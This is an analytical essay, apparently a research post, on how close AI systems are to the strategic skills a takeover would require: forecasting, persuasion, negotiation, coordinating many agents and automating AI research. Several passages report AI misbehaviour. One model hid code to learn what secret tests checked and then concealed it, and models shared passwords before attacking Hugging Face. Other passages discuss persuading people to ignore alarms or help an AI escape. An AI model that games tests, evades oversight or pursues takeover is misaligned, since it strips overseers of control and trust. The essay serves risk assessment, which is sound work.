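The tournament doesn't prove that AI is better than the best human forecasters, who may not have entered. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. It also cites a stronger finding from the Forecasting Research Institute, which announced in July that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. The tournament's questions also covered only about four months. One forecaster at Mantic, another AI forecasting company, thinks people are still better at predicting events years ahead, though AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

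Most of this skill seems to come from general-purpose models. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post, an AI forecaster is usually a model like ChatGPT or Claude running inside a program that guides it through a long research process. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from the same blog, puts unmodified models only about six months behind the specialised systems. One man built the cup's winning forecaster in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four companies that had together raised more than 15 million dollars. He could not have trained a leading model on that budget, so most of the skill must have come from existing models.

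AI companies may have given their general models some practice at forecasting, but forecasting uses skills they train anyway, such as searching for information and analysing data. The forecaster who works with Preseen thinks the AI's main advantage is doing in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He still thinks its judgement is generally worse than a person's. If he is right, AI has caught up in forecasting partly because it does so much research that it needs less judgement.

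Customers now pay for AI forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds have been the quickest to buy them. It also reports that the startup Mantic has worked for the British government and predicts changes in regulation for a large American company. Predicting what regulators will do would also be directly useful to an AI attempting a takeover.

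However, besides predicting what will happen, a planner has to compare what would happen after each action it could take. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts interviewed for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top human forecasters.

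A correct answer to a conditional question, such as whether unrest will grow if a government announces emergency powers, may not help a planner. Suppose governments usually announce emergency powers when unrest is already growing. A forecaster could correctly predict more unrest after an announcement even if the announcement itself reduces unrest, and a planner who took the prediction as advice would make the wrong choice. Researchers also can't grade such advice simply by waiting, because they never see what would have happened if the planner had chosen differently.

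### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a randomly assigned persuader, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

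The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved participants compared with the control group, and how much further the AI models moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

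The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues later let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This coaching did not significantly improve their results. No human persuader's individual estimate was higher than the AI average.

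In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's lead seems to come mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Under those limits it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive each group was. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. These results don't suggest that the AI understands people exceptionally well, but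 even at human speed it matched some of the best debaters in the world.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on new donations after about four and a half months. This fading would matter a lot to an AI trying to build a loyal political movement, though it might talk to people repeatedly, and nobody has tested whether that makes the effect last. It would matter much less if the AI only needed someone to make one decision, such as approving a payment or ignoring an alarm.

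The stakes in the experiments were also low. Participants gave up nothing by agreeing with a policy and donated at most £1, while someone who helped an AI system escape could lose their job or go to prison. That person might also have been warned about the AI and could ask colleagues for advice. Hackenburg and colleagues tested strangers who had chosen to take part, and they point out that people may be more easily persuaded by someone they already know and trust.

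The researchers used ordinary commercial models and gave them instructions but no extra training. Persuasion at this level therefore seems to be largely a by-product of writing quickly and knowing a great deal. Companies may also have rewarded it indirectly when they trained models on people's ratings of replies. Training for it directly would be fairly easy, because a donation or a change in someone's rating of a claim can serve as the grade. Hackenburg and colleagues have published only 24 example conversations, partly because others could use transcripts labelled with their effects to train models to persuade.

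### Opponents and bargaining

In most of these tests, nobody is trying to stop the AI. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways the tasks behind its original time horizons differ from real work. None of the tasks involved other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and few punished mistakes. METR said that competing or coordinating with other agents would probably make tasks harder. A struggle for power would involve all three, so a long time horizon is weak evidence that a system could win one.

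The board game Diplomacy comes closer. Seven players negotiate in private and then move at once, so everyone needs allies and any ally may break a promise. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an online league. Meta built it for this one game, combining a language model trained on messages between players with a planning program that predicted players' moves. Cicero shows that developers can train AI to negotiate against people when the rules are fixed and the winner is clear. General-purpose models have since played whole games of Diplomacy against one another without special training, but beating other models is weak evidence of how they would do against skilled people.

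Prediction markets are competitive, since traders make money by being right when others are wrong. One of Preseen's founders used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the American market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in the site's history. Results like this attract attention because they are rare, so luck may have played a large part. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, made a more ordinary 6% on $100,000 between June and September. Traders have to adapt as rivals improve, but they don't need to win anyone's trust or hide a plan for years.

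Cheating on tests gives a little evidence of how well models can outwit the people watching them. During METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests checked. The Decoder reports that it also tried to hide what it had done, but was noticed. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so obvious, but warned that if later models seemed to misbehave much less, they might have learned to avoid being caught.

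### Coordinating many agents

Companies already sell products in which one AI agent directs others, but much of the work is easy to divide. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could each take one without talking to the others. Forecasting systems divide research similarly. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system about the future of the common cold. Within two minutes, the system had three agents working and had read 16 websites. A developer can grade this kind of coordination by checking the final answer.

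Work is much harder to coordinate when each part depends on the others. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might need to exchange information, and a thousand agents form almost 500,000. Managers can reduce the number of conversations, but then somebody has to decide what each agent needs to know. Training also becomes harder, because a grader that checks only the group's result gives the same reward to an agent that solved the problem and one that hindered the work.

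Companies have strong reasons to improve coordination among AI agents. The OpenAI researchers who use its models most are probably running many agents at once. At the 90th percentile, a researcher's daily use reached 23,000 dollars at list prices in October, about twice as much as in September. Before attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's models shared passwords and techniques, though nobody had asked them to work together. That suggests some coordination can arise without deliberate training, at least among similar models that share a task. A takeover might also require holding together a coalition of people who could each gain by leaving it.

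### Which parts companies train

Companies clearly train AI to carry out long software projects and to direct agents whose work divides easily. Forecasting skill seems to be a by-product of other training, though specialised companies now train for it directly. Persuasion skill probably came from general training too, and any company that sells fundraising or sales agents has a reason to train it further. In both forecasting and persuasion, AI matched or beat skilled people mainly by gathering or producing information faster than they could. This supports the argument that commercial and dangerous skills overlap, because a system can become dangerously good at part of strategy without learning to do it the way people do.

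But the same strength may not help with choosing what to aim for, knowing whom to trust or deciding when to abandon a plan. METR's results on judgement suggest that these skills lag well behind coding, and companies will find them harder to train because programs can't easily grade them. It is still unclear whether commercial training will close the gap in a few years or not at all.

None of these results shows whether one system can combine these skills against determined opponents. A company could test this without staging anything like a takeover. It might give an AI team and an experienced human team equal budgets and six months to win the same customers, with each free to respond to the other. Using real customers would keep the AI from winning by exploiting flaws in a simulation. One contest would prove little, because luck plays a large part in business. Running enough of them to be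 confident would be slow and expensive, which would also make it hard for companies to train AI on them.

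## Automated AI research as a route to the other skills

A company with no good way to train AI in strategy might still get a strategically skilled system by building AI systems that do AI research. Those systems might find training methods that let their successors learn strategy from very little practice. Among the skills a takeover would require, AI research is unusual because progress in it could give later systems skills that no human developer set out to train, while practice at hacking mainly improves hacking.

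AI companies are openly trying to automate AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Sam Altman's expectation that OpenAI will have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and a 2025 prediction by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that one was "a few years away". The companies would want such a system even if they could never sell it, because it would help them improve everything else they make.

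### From coding to strategy

The route depends on five steps:

1. AI systems write the code that AI research needs.
2. They run experiments and fix whatever breaks.
3. They choose which questions to pursue, and recognise when an approach has failed.
4. They discover much better ways for AI systems to learn.
5. Systems built with those methods quickly learn almost any skill, including strategy against human opponents.

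AI systems already do much of the coding. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that each of its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, but such a large increase would be hard to explain if AI weren't writing much of the code.

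The evidence on running experiments is also strong. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports progress on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they scored at the top of the scale. However, reproducing a study is easier than designing one, because somebody has already decided what to test.

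Evidence on whether AI can choose good research directions is mixed. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions during AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But choosing a good next step in someone else's project is easier than deciding which project is worth months of work.

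AI systems have also improved some existing training methods, for example by finding faster ways to train a small language model. A method that let models learn new kinds of skill from a tiny fraction of the usual data would be a much bigger discovery, and no AI system is publicly known to have found one. It is also an assumption that such a method would let models learn strategy. This is plausible because people learn strategy from limited experience, but nobody has observed an AI system doing the same.

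### Forecasts of what automated research would lead to

Around January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecast when AI would help a company's researchers as much as making them all work ten times faster. He thought there was a 25% chance of this by January 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. His median estimate was that AI that could plausibly take over immediately, if nobody took countermeasures, would follow about two years later.

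Greenblatt expected this gap to be short because faster research would improve AI software directly, then help design and produce better chips, and probably attract much more investment. He estimated the two years by judgement rather than calculation and presented the figure only as his own view, though he said colleagues at Redwood and METR had similar views about when the tenfold speed-up would arrive.

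A later post, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. It also describes AI as strongest at large software tasks that are easy to check and need little original thought. That strength is evidence that AI could handle the coding step, but weaker evidence that it could choose research directions.

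The first automated researchers might also be few. Greenblatt imagined an AI that was as good as top human experts but cost ten times as much, charging 3,000 dollars for work that a human expert would do in an hour for 300. A company with 15 million dollars' worth of computing per hour could run 5,000 copies. Working around the clock, they would do the work of about 20,000 people. This is far below Karnofsky's estimate of hundreds of millions of copies, but if efficiency improved fiftyfold in a year, they could do the work of a million people.

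Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, describes six milestones on her blog Planned Obsolescence. They are three levels of automation for AI research and the same three for AI production, which includes the chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. The table gives her rough timings for AI research.

| Level | What would happen without the people | Expected timing for AI research |
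|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI would still make some progress | Within a couple of years, and possibly already |
| Parity | Progress would slow by less than if the AI were gone | About two years after adequacy |
| Supremacy | Progress would speed up | Within another year |

Adequacy is a much higher standard than usefulness. Tractors have greatly increased harvests, but they would stand idle if every farmer disappeared. Cotra thinks current AI agents would probably get stuck within weeks if they had to replace all human AI researchers, though she is unsure.

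She expects the systems that emerge from automated research to learn new skills from "orders of magnitude less data" than today's systems need. Her examples include mining, making semiconductors and controlling robots. If these systems could also learn strategy from so little data, the shortage of training environments for it would matter much less. But she doesn't explain which discoveries would make learning from so little data possible.

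Cotra says that once AI systems reached supremacy in AI production, every country would depend on a fully automated military, and the systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. They may be able to succeed much earlier than that. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks AI will be able to sustain itself without people fairly soon, while Lee thinks that might never happen. They discuss the limits of humanoid robots and the practical knowledge that workers rarely write down.

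An AI system might not need to replace those workers before taking power, since it could keep them working. Greenblatt and Mallen call an AI system takeover-capable if it would have more than a 25% chance of taking over when nobody else had powerful AI. Assuming AI surpasses top human experts before 2040, they think there is about a 60% chance that a developer will build such a system before AI has raised chip production more than tenfold above its existing trend. The order matters because building the factories for that increase would take years and make it obvious to governments how powerful AI had become.

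One reader objected that the 25% standard might already be met, because any company would have a huge advantage if it were the only one with powerful AI. Greenblatt agreed that the definition was problematic. These forecasts are therefore about the position of the system's owner as well as the system's skill.

### What companies report about their own progress

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

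The definition doesn't include a required success rate for the intern. OpenAI's agents fail most research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so they probably fail most that would take days. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI reports 3.1 workdays of agent work for each human workday. That figure measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

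Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by a measure Anthropic published, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). Claude "leads" at level 4, where it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5.

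Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages, which may leave out a researcher's private thinking about what to try. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. The increase since February is so large that some of it is very likely real, but outsiders can't check the exact share.

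Even an accurate share would not tell us how much faster research had become. If AI did part of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the work AI does).

With a share of 26%, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Greenblatt's tenfold speed-up would require a share of 90%. The calculation assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but a company might run many more experiments once they became easier to run. Still, it shows why the parts AI does badly come to limit the overall speed most. The Decoder reports that human code review is already the bottleneck at Anthropic.

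Estimates of the actual speed-up vary widely. Anthropic staff surveyed for the Mythos Preview system card reported a roughly fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times, and suggests that well-informed Anthropic employees would also pick a figure closer to 1.5 than 4. People may report the speed-up on tasks they use AI for and forget the time they spend on everything else.

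Anthropic says its models have recently improved faster because of human researchers, but outsiders can do little to check such claims. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says public information on automated AI research is "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases", and warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

### Agents given real research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran an outside test of the hardest part of the work. They gave AI agents the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model usually handles.

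The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, they had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chips for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix a bug in the software running the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing, but they didn't help with the experiments. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

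The agents' initial ideas were also reasonable, and resembled the human researchers' early approaches. But when those ideas ran into difficulty, the agents rejected promising ones after small, weak experiments and settled for less interesting claims. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. David Africa, who graded its paper, said that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

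Both agents sent their drafts to several AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded to the criticism mostly by adding caveats and further checks, when they needed a new approach. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the company's own agent software. That agent found a more realistic data set but made many of the same mistakes. It also spent its whole budget in just over two days, leaving almost nothing for improving the paper.

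This is good evidence that those agents could do the engineering but lacked the judgement to direct it. It is much weaker evidence about AI research in general, because there were only two questions and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Some members of the team, including Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team released the reviews and much of the other material so that others can check their interpretation.

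They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research. This suggests that a company can restrict the skill in the products it sells. But it has a strong reason to keep the full skill for its own use, so public restrictions would do little to prevent automated research inside the company.

The failed papers also suggest that grading a paper is easier for AI than writing a good one, so a developer could train research judgement by rewarding agents for work that AI reviewers approve. But the reviewers in this test saw no good papers from the agents, so it is unclear whether they recognised bad research or simply reject nearly everything.

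### When a feedback loop fades and when it grows

Full automation would not guarantee that AI progress kept accelerating. Better AI does more research, but each further improvement may also be harder to find. Greenblatt and Mallen look at whether each doubling of AI research labour would take more or less time than the one before. In a simple model,

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × increase in difficulty ÷ increase in research done.

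Suppose it takes 12 months to make the software improvements that double the amount of AI research. If each doubling is 2.5 times as hard as the last, the next will take 12 × 2.5 ÷ 2 = 15 months, since twice as much research is being done. The following two will take about 19 and 23 months, so the loop gradually slows. If each doubling is only 1.5 times as hard as the last, the times will be 12, 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months, and the loop will speed up.

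In both cases the AI ends up doing 16 times as much research, but the fading loop takes nearly six years and the growing one less than three. A loop can therefore fade and still produce very capable systems, especially if those systems were already close to the level a takeover requires. The growing loop can't continue as described, because its doubling times add up to 48 months and it would complete infinitely many doublings in that time. A shortage of chips, the time needed to train each new model, or some other limit would slow it down first.

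Cunningham and colleagues apply a similar test to real AI development. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if a company had no additional staff or computing power. In their rough calculation, the loop grows if

return to research × extra research per point of capability × points of capability gained from better methods > 1.

They measure capability with Epoch AI's index. They set the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of training methods and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. A 2.7-fold improvement in methods adds about 6.5 points to the index. For the loop to grow, each additional point must therefore increase the research done by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

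The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If Anthropic's researchers had become four times as productive since then, their productivity would have risen about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. If Redwood's guess of 1.55 times is right, the gain is less than 3% per point.

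But the required figure is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that training methods have recently become ten times as efficient each year. If research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1, and each point would need to add only about 7%. The loop would then already be growing if the fourfold gain were correct, but not if Redwood's guess were correct. Research effort may also have grown faster recently, which would raise the required figure again. OpenAI says the share of its research computing used to run coding models rose a hundredfold in six months.

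The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became more useful to researchers. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is probably not self-sustaining yet, but the feedback is getting stronger and could become self-sustaining soon.

In an earlier analysis, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) were more confident about what full automation would do. They found that AI software had probably been improving faster than the number of researchers working on it was growing. They argued that if AI replaced those researchers, it could plausibly produce dramatically better systems within months without new hardware. This doesn't contradict the newer result, because that result is about a time when people still do much of the research.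 When AI does all of it, an improvement in AI increases the whole research workforce.

Both analyses recognise that a shortage of computing power for testing ideas could slow research. Eth and Davidson argue that more efficient methods would also reduce the computing power experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements helped mainly with very large training runs, in which case better methods would help less without more chips. Greenblatt and Mallen think there is about an even chance that software improvements alone could sustain the acceleration.

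Progress might also come in spurts. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, even a perfect AI programmer can at most double its speed. AI could quickly make all such improvements, and progress would then slow unless AI had also become good at the parts of research that are harder to check.

### Strategic skill or higher test scores

A faster research loop would not necessarily produce strategic skill. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own methods, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could keep getting better at optimising training programs while hardly improving at negotiation, because better training programs would do little to supply the missing negotiation data. Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration in narrow capabilities more likely in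 the near term. It would mainly affect software, mathematics and games, where a program can check the result.

This is close to Reed's warning that automated research would mostly raise test scores. Data may also matter more than clever methods. Beren has argued that most progress in training methods really comes from better data. An automated researcher could build training environments for strategy, but it would have the same trouble human developers have making simulated opponents realistic.

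The best reply is that researchers can test how quickly a model learns without testing strategy. They could give two models a series of unfamiliar games and count how many attempts each needs to play well. An automated researcher could then look for training methods that lower that count, and if the games were varied enough, those methods might also work for skills that no program can grade. Cunningham and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that a narrow system optimizing for benchmark scores might find a way for models to keep learning from very few examples while people use them.

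This would help a great deal with strategy, but a model would still need experience. Suppose a model needs 10,000 six-month contests to learn how to outmanoeuvre a rival organisation, and a new method cuts that to ten. A company could run ten contests at once with real customers, as part of its ordinary business. If each had to build on the last, they would still take five years, and the rivals would be adapting throughout. The model could shorten this by learning from history and from other people's mistakes, as human strategists do.

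The agents' failures in the NeurIPS test are also relevant to strategy. A general who keeps sending supplies to a failing attack makes much the same mistake as an agent that keeps adding caveats to a failing paper. If companies train agents to abandon bad research projects and find better ones, those agents may have learned part of what a strategist needs, though a strategist must also deal with an opponent. If companies instead avoid the problem by having agents run millions of easily graded experiments, research could speed up enormously while the agents' judgement stayed poor. AI would then have to learn strategy through whatever learning methods those experiments happened to find.
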